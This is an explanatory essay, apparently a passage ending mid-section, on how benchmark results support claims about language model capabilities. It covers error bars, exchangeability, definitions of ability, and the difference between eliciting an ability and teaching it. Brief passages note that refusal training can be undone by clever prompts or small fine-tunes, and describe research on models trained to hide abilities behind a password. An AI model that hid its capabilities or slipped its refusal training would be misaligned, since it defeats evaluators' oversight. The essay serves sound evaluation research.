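# Generalising from Many Task Evaluations to Claims about What Language Models Can Do

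## What is inferred when test results become a claim about competence?

People find out what a language model can do mostly by giving it questions or jobs, scoring the answers and publishing an average. Developers, regulators and customers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason, write software or work through a chemistry problem. To answer that, they have to infer from the test results how the model would do on questions that weren't on the test. Psychologists and school examiners have worked on this kind of inference since the early twentieth century, but it remains unsettled for language models. Guidance on running tests can omit it. For example, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

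*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Tests record performance, and competence is an inference from the record. (What it means to have an ability that appears only under certain prompts, or only after certain training, is a difficulty of its own.)

### The parts of a test

An item is one question or problem, scored once per attempt. For example, an item in BIG-Bench Hard, a test from 2022, might ask whether the expression "not (True and False)" is true or false. A task is a kind of problem with its own instructions and scoring, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, and it contains many items. (In tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, one task is often a single problem.) A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks. BIG-Bench Hard has 23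 tasks, including date puzzles and keeping track of shuffled objects. Two of the tasks come in three sizes each, so *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports 27 sub-tasks, with 6,511 items in all.

The task class is the set of tasks that a general claim is about, including untested ones. For BIG-Bench Hard, it might be "short reasoning problems in text with one checkable answer". No complete list of such tasks exists.

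A model's score also depends on its prompt, training and scaffold, so strictly it describes the combination rather than the model alone. The prompt is the text that the evaluator sends to the model. It can be just the word "Question", the item and the word "Answer", or it can include instructions and worked examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand solved Boolean expressions. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. If the scaffold runs code, the model could pass the Boolean expression to an interpreter and copy out the result, and the item would no longer test whether the model can evaluate the expression itself.

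### Four claims of increasing reach

Suppose a model gets 200 of 250 Boolean items right, which is 80%, and also averages 80% over the whole suite. An evaluator might go on to make any of these claims:

1. The model scores 80% on these items.
2. It would score about 80% on new items of the same tasks.
3. It would score about 80% on new tasks of the same class.
4. It would do about as well on tasks of other classes, or in real use.

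A claim about how a model performs on these items requires little more than a correct answer key and enough reruns to average out chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

To generalise to new items, the evaluator has to assume that the 250 tested items resemble the untested ones and that the model did not see the tested items in training. The scores cannot confirm the resemblance because they cover only the tested items. Writing and testing 250 more would show whether the result holds for those items, but not whether it holds for the rest.

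Generalising to new tasks raises the same sampling problem as generalising to new items, except that the sample now consists of tasks. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, so a claim about the wider class of tasks rests on a sample of 23, however many items the benchmark contains. Testing a model on another thousand Boolean expressions would measure its skill at Boolean expressions more precisely, but it would add almost no evidence about whether the model can follow a legal argument.

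Inferring how a model will perform in real use is harder still. Even a perfect random sample from a class of tasks contains nothing from outside that class, so the evaluator needs some other reason to think that the test and the work draw on the same ability. Researchers look for such reasons when they study construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

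### What the error bar covers

Evaluators usually report a score with a margin of error, which they calculate from the standard error. The standard error is the typical difference between a sample's average and the population's average due to chance in which items were sampled. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the item scores, a measure of their spread, by the square root of the number of items. If a model answers 80% of 250 right-or-wrong items correctly, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the standard error is 0.4/√250, or about 2.5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

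A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 75% to 85%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 250 items and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true rate in the population.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the expected score on the exact items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is the expected score over the wider population of items that the benchmark is treated as sampling. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed and only the model's responses to them vary by chance. According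 to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators who report a margin of error should therefore state which accuracy it describes.

Neither interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. When "80%, plus or minus 5" is used to support a claim about reasoning in general, the margin applies only to a much narrower claim about performance on the chosen tasks.

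### Exchangeability, and where it comes from

Inferring competence from test results assumes that tested and untested cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change what we expect of them. Suppose an evaluator sees two tasks, one from the suite and one from outside it. If knowing which is which would change the evaluator's prediction of the model's score, the tasks are not exchangeable. Random sampling makes cases exchangeable because chance alone decides which ones are tested. Without random sampling, evaluators have to judge whether the cases are exchangeable.

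The judgement would be difficult to defend for BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how its makers chose its 23 tasks from the more than 200 in BIG-Bench. They dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked a human baseline, or did not use multiple choice or exact matching. They also dropped tasks on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. These rules are sensible for building a hard test that can be marked automatically, but they make the 23 tasks systematically different from those left out. The last rule also makes the selection depend on what models in 2022 did poorly.

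Those failures have largely gone. Tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Leading models came close to perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and in 2025 researchers replaced each task with a new, harder one that calls on similar reasoning. On the new benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model at first averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. The near-perfect scores had not carried over, though the drop combines the effects of new tasks and harder tasks, and the averaging method gives low scores extra weight. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard already listed Google's Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%.

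### What random sampling can and cannot deliver

When evaluators sample test items at random, the average score on those items approaches the average over the population they came from as the sample grows. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that this guarantee needs no assumption about the model. It holds whether the answers come from a neural network, a lookup table or a person typing.

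The guarantee holds only for that population. Wu and colleagues study how many test questions it takes to estimate a model's average on each of m separate populations of items to within a margin ε. With no structure linking the populations, the number grows in proportion to m/ε², so each new population requires about as many questions as the first. The proof uses a model whose success rate on each population is set by an independent coin toss, so results on one carry no information about the next. Real tasks are surely more related than that, but an evaluator has to assume or demonstrate the relation. Wu and colleagues show that where the populations overlap enough, the number of questions needed can fall substantially.

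Claims that a model *always* gets something right are harder to support. Suppose a task has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a model fails only on one unbroken block of a million of them, placed at random. An evaluator who tries 270,000 inputs has at least a 75% chance of missing the block entirely, in which case the results will be identical to a flawless model's. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect: even if the evaluator knows that the model is a fairly small logical circuit, no feasible number of black-box queries can reliably distinguish zero failures from a great many. Because the faulty model errs on fewer than one input in a million, the test results are still good evidence that it scores close to 100%, but not that it never fails.

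Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. The only conclusion that follows from sampling conditions alone is what they call generalization, an inference from the score on a benchmark to the expected score on further data from the same source. It is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Even here, they note, nobody can directly test the assumption that the items are independent draws from one distribution.

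Their main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard measure of progress in computer vision. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by imitating the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected. Years of tuning against the old test seems a less likely cause, because the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models. So even a careful attempt to produce new items of the same task changed the scores, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

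Any inference beyond generalization needs a further argument about validity. Extrapolating to other benchmarks requires evidence that performance holds up across related problems and data, and that results under one scoring method are informative about results under others. A conclusion about image classification itself requires an argument that the benchmark captures the task, that the data represent its categories and that the scoring reflects success. ImageNet's scoring is an odd measure of success because it gave a model full credit for labelling a miniature schnauzer correctly in any of five guesses, even if the other four were tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more strongly than claims about how often they err.

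Claims that something *cannot* be done must also meet extra conditions. In a contest to predict the lives of 15-year-olds from survey data, all 160 entries did badly. This doesn't establish that such lives are unpredictable, because the evidence did not rule out too little data or missing information as the reason. Decisions based on a score need further justification, because they also involve costs, benefits and fairness.

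### The theory inside an average

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the plain average as the secure starting point. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads even that average as a measure of capability has already adopted a theory of what capability is. Averaging belongs to classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. The error must average zero and be unrelated to ability, and all items count equally, as if they were exchangeable.

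Item response theory assumes instead that a latent ability determines the chance of success on each item. This ability is not observed directly but inferred from the pattern of successes and failures. The theory uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. In the simplest version, x is the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is 2 above difficulty and falls to 12% when ability is 2 below. Further increases in ability add less and less. Under this theory, it matters which items a model got right.

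Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same data, the results of seven open models on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and a simpler suite, LMEntry. Averages and latent abilities mostly ranked the models alike. But one model that was equally accurate at judging whether words belong to a category and at spotting sarcasm had a lower estimated ability on sarcasm, because the sarcasm items were easier. Two other theories, which describe a model by its separate skills, gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same responses because the analyst had listed different skills. In one, weak movie recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. The other also included world knowledge, which could explain part of the failure, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

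This is a small demonstration, and the agreement on rankings suggests that the choice of theory matters less for comparing models than for describing what a model can do. It may be a more serious problem in practice that theories built for people treat errors as noise, whereas language models' performance shifts systematically with wording, settings and context. A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so if a model handles their style badly, adding more items in that style will not cancel the error.

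Some engineers object that they want a quick number for comparing versions and do not care what it measures. Others care only whether a score predicts results in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes, but reply that people reuse scores for claims about progress or safety, where the unstated assumptions start to matter. That seems right, and engineers can still use a quick number to compare versions.

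The assumptions also have to fit the particular model. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a capability only once someone has validated it for the system under test, and that systems with different optimisation histories can earn the same score for different reasons. A model trained on thousands of Boolean puzzles and a model that has never seen one might both get 200 of the 250 right, but the score is better evidence of general reasoning in the second model.

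## What does it mean that a model can do something if prompted or trained to?

When a model fails a test, the evaluator can often get a better result by rewording the prompt, adding worked examples or training the model a little. The claim that the model can do the task is then conditional on that help. How strongly it supports saying that the model could do the task all along depends on how much help the condition allows.

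The philosophers Harding and Sharadin hold, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" (*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, 2024). They borrow the idea from a long debate about human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and says that mere objects have dispositions, as a glass is disposed to break when struck. Harding and Sharadin assume that current models are not agents, but their sense of "trying" requires no will or intention, and people already talk about what artefacts can do.

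### Three requirements

A crude test of whether a model can add is to ask it for 23 + 34 once and see whether it answers 57. Harding and Sharadin name three requirements that this test does not meet.

Whether a model can do something depends partly on how reliably it does it. A program that picks every word at random will very occasionally print the right answer to any question, yet it can do almost nothing. Evidence of ability therefore has to come from many queries. A single failure is equally weak evidence of inability, because ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring software can cause it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

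An account of ability must also separate competence from performance. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a badly lit room, even if they make mistakes there. Similarly, a language model's results change with the prompt, the method of picking each next word, and even the way software splits the text into fragments. Harding and Sharadin therefore identify the model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers learned in training, and treat everything else as background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* has since adopted this division.

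*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a gap of this kind in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solutions to other problems, either all correct or all with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the difference grew with the size of the model. The researchers concluded that Codex was capable of better code than it was writing. Codex might instead have done worse because the buggy prompts were unfamiliar, but they thought this unlikely because the public code it trained on contains plenty of bugs.

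Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Real cases are less obvious. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts give wrong answers.

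Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners implicitly use a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. A model could meet that definition with a prompt that listed all the answers. So they add a condition: a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X *whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output*.

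### Testing for an attempt

They turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators, which might go like this for addition:

1. Decide what counts as success and write many queries, say 500 pairs of two-digit numbers with their sums.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as a bare question, a question with five worked examples, and a question that asks for the working.
3. Run every query under every set of conditions.
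4. Check whether each output was an attempt at addition, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that were not.
5. Judge reliability on the outputs that remain. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it is able to add. Otherwise it is not.

To test whether a model is attempting a problem such as 23 + 34, the evaluator changes the input and runs the model again. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if "+" becomes "plus", which only changes the wording. A model that was told to output 57 will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the evaluator discards its answer. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model had happened to output 57, rewording the question would probably have changed the answer, and the evaluator would discard that too. A wrong answer can still pass the test. For example, a model that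 always forgets to carry will give 52 for 27 + 35 however the question is worded, so the evaluator counts this as an attempt that failed.

The distinction helps explain why different interventions work. In Harding and Sharadin's view, worked examples mainly get the model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it attempts the task. Developers train chatbots on human feedback to make them refuse harmful requests, and this mostly makes the models attempt them less often. The training seems to leave the ability in place, since a clever prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back.

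Discarding outputs can, however, make a model look more capable than it is. If the model attempts only 20 of the 500 sums and gets them all right, its success rate on attempts is 100%, but those may be the 20 easiest sums. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability where the model attempts only a narrow range of queries. The test can also mistake an unreliable attempt for no attempt. Suppose a model adds 300 of the pairs correctly under any wording, but makes errors on the other 200 that vary with the wording. The evaluator would discard those 200, because rewording changes the answers, and would report that the model adds almost perfectly. Anyone who uses the procedure should report how many outputs they discarded and the success rate over all the queries.

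The test uses only outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same output for every input. For some tasks, such as translation, the evaluator cannot reword the input harmlessly because almost any change to it changes the problem. If an evaluator suspects that a model has memorised the test questions, it is unclear how much rewording would be enough to find out. Harding and Sharadin accept these limits and suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the model's internal computations.

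The phrase "some set of background conditions" is probably the weakest part of the definition, because it allows any prompt. The condition about attempts excludes a prompt that contains the answers, since the model would only be copying them, but it allows a prompt that contains the method. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can add but cannot multiply until a prompt explains and demonstrates the whole multiplication algorithm. Its answers are then correct, change with the numbers, and stay the same when the question is reworded. By the definition, this model could multiply before anyone wrote the prompt, which is a strange conclusion.

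Searching through many prompts also lets chance inflate the best score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries each on a separate set of 100 queries. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. Testing the winning prompt on fresh queries removes this error, but doesn't solve the problem of prompts that teach the model the task.

Evaluators who care about a particular product can use a narrower definition. Harding and Sharadin suggest holding fixed whatever the user cannot change, which for a commercial chatbot is usually everything except the prompt. They imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The product would then lack the harmful ability, although the model inside it would still have it.

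If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to call it able to produce hate speech. Philosophers have long raised similar cases against conditional definitions of human ability. One could repair the definition by asking whether the model has some practically available action, meaning one it is reasonably likely to perform, that would produce hate speech if attempted. Harding and Sharadin mention this repair but do not build it into their definition.

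### How much help does the condition allow?

Saying that a model "can" do a task could mean at least four things. The model might succeed with an ordinary prompt, with the best known prompt, after training on a few examples, or after extensive training. Suppose a model evaluates 40% of Boolean expressions correctly with an ordinary prompt, 70% with the best known prompt, 85% after training on 20 examples, and 98% after training on 50,000. All four figures can be true at once, and any of them would be misleading if reported without how the model was prompted or trained.

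Results under normal prompting show ordinary users what to expect. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines capability as average performance over a range of prompts and queries, which must clear a threshold and be robust to small changes of wording. This can give a different result from Harding and Sharadin's definition. A model might succeed 95% of the time with one prompt and 20% of the time with each of nine others. Its average is 27.5%, so with a threshold of 50% it lacks the capability, but under Harding and Sharadin's definition it has the capability because of the one good prompt. The average is more useful to a customer, while the best prompt matters more to a safety evaluator who worries about what a determined user could get out of the model.

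A claim about how well a model performs with the best prompt found depends on how hard people searched. It gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt. Harding and Sharadin also consider it the fairer basis for comparing models, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's definition it produces a new model. Success after training is therefore only indirect evidence about the original model. This evidence is stronger when less training was needed, and they suggest using the amount of computation to measure how hard the ability was to bring out. Training is also less practical. As Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out, developers can prompt one model to test many capabilities, whereas fine-tuning for a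 dangerous task means training on that particular task.

Success after extensive training is mostly evidence of what the model can learn, though the model may already have had some ability before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes capability by a model's chance of solving each problem. Success is practically impossible below one threshold and reliable above a second, higher one. If a model solved a problem once in 200 attempts before training and 190 times in 200 afterwards, the training made a rare success reliable. If the model never succeeded beforehand, the case for a new ability is stronger, but 200 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about 1.5%. Failure under any of these conditions also doesn't rule out success with a different prompt or more training.

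### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The Codex paper defines capability so as to distinguish a model that cannot do what the user wants from one that can but doesn't. AI safety researcher Beth Barnes repeated the definition in her 2021 post *Call for research on evaluating alignment*. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity does not show in its ordinary behaviour. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that people can get the model to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The second is that the model is capable of a larger task that it could not perform without performing this one.

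The condition on prompting and training is close to circular, because it allows a technique only if the technique adds no new ability, and whether it does is usually what we want to find out. The limit on data doesn't help much. If a model was originally trained on ten trillion words, a thousandth of that is ten billion words, or about 100,000 long books, which could teach a model a good deal of chemistry. In the replies to the post, Barnes says the fine-tuning should be minimal, so that it reveals what the model had already learned, but admits to having no precise definition of "minimal".

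If a prompt improves a model's result without giving information that would help a human do the task, Barnes treats this as a sign that the model was performing below its ability. Presenting a question as a text to complete would not help a person, so if it helps the model, the model probably had the ability already. Instructions for multiplying would help a person who can only add, so they look like teaching. Worked examples are harder to classify because they can show both the format the evaluator wants and how to solve the problem.

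One commenter on the post objected that nobody can tell from the outside whether a model meets the condition about a larger task, though this condition seems easier to apply. A model that adds three-digit numbers may not be able to add single digits on their own. It may rely on another step that contains the answer to the smaller problem, but be unable to separate that answer out. For instance, it might have learned to handle digits only in pairs. Barnes agreed that the condition needs assumptions about the model's internals, and suggested that bundled knowledge may be close enough if a little thought or training would unbundle it. Barnes also raised the more troubling possibility that a model might use knowledge in its plans that no prompt or fine-tuning could get it to state, much as people have subconscious knowledge they cannot report. In that case prompting and training would miss an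 ability that matters, and success on a larger task might be the only outward evidence of it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much a model learns when people fine-tune it. Their measure uses the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. The cost of an answer is −log₂ p bits, so an answer that the model considers a coin toss costs 1 bit, and one to which it gives 95% costs about 0.07. During training, the researchers record the cost of each new example just before the model learns from it, and add up the costs. They then subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

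excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training example when the model first processes it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The result estimates how much information the model learned from the training data that also helps on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing on true-or-false questions and, after training on 100 examples each, give 95% probability to the correct answer. One reaches that level after the first example. Its loss is about 0.93 bits higher than the finished model's on that example and the same on the other 99, so its excess description length is about 0.93 bits. The other keeps guessing through the first 60 examples before it reaches that level, so its excess description length is about 56 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after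 training, but it seems natural to say that training elicited an ability in the quick learner and taught one to the slow learner.

A single example can be enough when the model only needs to know which kind of answer to give. Donoway and colleagues point out that the correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what the questioner wants, and one example can show the model which is meant. By contrast, when a model is being taught a task with many separate parts, it may have to see nearly all of them before it does well, so the information it absorbs per example tends to rise for a while before it falls.

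*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters gave up to half of the improvement available from fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, so most of what the improved model used must have been in it before this training. Both results describe favourable cases.

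The measure depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can give a different figure for the same model and data. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst that has little to do with the ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A model can still learn something new from a small amount of information. The multiplication algorithm, for example, fits on a page, and a model can learn it from that page because it can already read English and add. It seems more informative to report how much help the model needed and what the help contained than to decide whether to call it eliciting or teaching.

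### Which open questions have answers?

Anwar and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers had no agreed definition of capability. This was the most basic of the questions they listed as obstacles to drawing general conclusions from behavioural tests. They offered three candidate definitions. A capability could be correct behaviour over a stated range of inputs, such as addition of whole numbers below 1,000. It could be a computation that exists somewhere inside the network, whether or not the model uses it. Or it could be one of the hidden factors that account for differences in scores across many models. Researchers have not agreed on one since. Definitions from 2026 alone include an average over prompts, a chance of success on each problem, and a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

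They also asked how anyone could prove that a model lacks a capability without testing every possible input. The answer so far is discouraging for black-box tests, because the reasoning behind Wu and colleagues' theorem on rare failures also implies that no feasible number of queries can rule out rare successes.

There has been more progress on distinguishing a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but fails to use it. Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts is a partial answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers another. It measures performance on a task alone, then with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks supplied, and then with false ones. If a model cannot count the red cubes in a picture until someone tells it which cubes are red, the trouble probably lies in recognising colours. This shows which ability is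 at fault, but the model might still recognise colours under a better prompt.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably evaluators can bring out a model's abilities. They trained models to hide abilities behind a password, compared methods for bringing them out, and found that fine-tuning worked best.

The question with the most direct answer is how to distinguish abilities that prompting or training reveals from those it creates. Anwar and colleagues suggested using information theory to draw this distinction, and excess description length does so, at least for fine-tuning.

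Another question is how much of a system's success is due to the language model when it works with tools and other software. Harding and Sharadin advise treating any software that stays the same across all evaluations as part of the model. This clarifies what the claim is about, but not how much of the success is due to the language model rather than the other software.

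## How far does a score carry over to new questions of the same kind?

Suppose a model with a fixed prompt and scaffold answers 140 of 200 benchmark questions correctly. That 70% estimates both its benchmark accuracy and its generalized accuracy, but the estimate of generalized accuracy usually needs a wider margin of error, because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written.

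*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. Its generalized accuracy still has sampling error, because a different set of problems might have contained more that it can solve. With 200 problems, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.

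The same can happen to the gap between two models. Suppose models A and B never change their answers. Both get 110 of the 200 questions right, A alone gets another 30, and B alone gets another 20, so A scores 70% and B scores 65%. A is 5 points better on this benchmark, and rerunning it will not change that. But A's lead depends on the 50 questions that only one model got right, and another 200 questions could easily have favored B. The 95% interval for the gap in generalized accuracy runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the data do not establish that A is better on questions of this kind.

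Sometimes only a fixed set of questions matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Ye adds the audit of a fixed collection of items. Most other conclusions people draw from benchmarks, such as that one model is better at mathematics, are about new questions, so generalized accuracy is the relevant quantity.

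### More questions or more attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on question i is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question, and εᵢ is the luck of a particular attempt. If the model attempts each of n questions K times, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

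√[(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n]

Var(x) measures how much the expected score differs from question to question, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single attempt. When each question is marked right or wrong and attempted once, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and the standard error is √(E[σ²]/(nK)).

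More questions reduce both kinds of error, while more attempts reduce only the luck of the attempts. Miller illustrates this with a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. The formulas then give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Questions | Attempts at each | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
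| 200 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

An evaluator limited to 800 answers can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely by asking 800 questions once each than by asking 200 questions four times each. With 200 questions, no number of attempts per question brings the standard error below 2.0 points.

On real benchmarks, repetition may help even less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most. These figures depend on the temperature,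 a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

They still recommend two or three runs per problem, because a single run cannot show how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from luck. Calculating the right interval for benchmark accuracy requires knowing both.

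Five runs on 99 problems give 495 results, but using n = 495 in the usual formula gives an interval of the wrong width. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy, because repeated attempts at one problem do not count as separate problems. For benchmark accuracy, it was about twice as wide as it should be.

Some evaluators lower the temperature to zero so that the answers stop varying. Miller advises against this unless zero is the setting they want to study. In the example above, suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model at temperature zero always gives the answer it previously favoured. Its expected score on each question becomes 0 or 1, and Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The luck has moved into the differences between questions, where repeating the questions can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature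 can also change the average score. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct option as its score, which removes the luck without altering the model's behaviour.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the benchmark's makers drew each question independently. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of the questions about it, so we learn less from five questions about one passage than from five questions about different passages.

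Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. The product is positive when the model gets both questions right or both wrong, and negative when it gets only one right. If results within groups tend to agree, the sum is positive and the error grows.

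For equal groups of m questions, the correction amounts to multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The model that scored 70% on 200 questions has an ordinary standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. If the questions came in 40 groups of five with a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is √2.6, about 1.6, and the standard error is 5.2 points. The 95% interval widens from 64–76% to 60–80%, and the 200 questions give about as precise an estimate as 77 independent ones would.

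Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the benchmark gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the correction from the scores rather than guess it from a benchmark's layout.

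### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. The standard error of the average difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. For models A and B above, the separate standard errors are 3.2 and 3.4 points and r is 0.43. The paired formula gives 3.5 points, against 4.7 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so the saving is usually worth having, and it costs nothing.

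Repeating each question also helps more in a paired comparison than it does for a single score, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty and what remains is often mostly luck in the answers. Wang gives the example of two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, the gap between them has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The small gains from repetition that Zhou and colleagues measured are consistent with this, because they were for one model's score at a time. But on their own leaderboard, even paired comparisons with five runs per problem could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models.

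An evaluator can work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. Miller's formula, for a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists, comes to

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

where δ is the gap and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. V is about 0.25 for models A and B, so confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 780 questions. Miller's own example assumes a smaller V, 1/9, and needs 969 questions for a gap of 3 points. Many benchmarks are smaller than that, and a lead of a point or two on one of them is weak evidence about new questions.

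### Modelling the difficulty of each item

The methods above start from averages. A generalized linear mixed model instead tries to explain every individual answer. A simple version for several language models and one benchmark is

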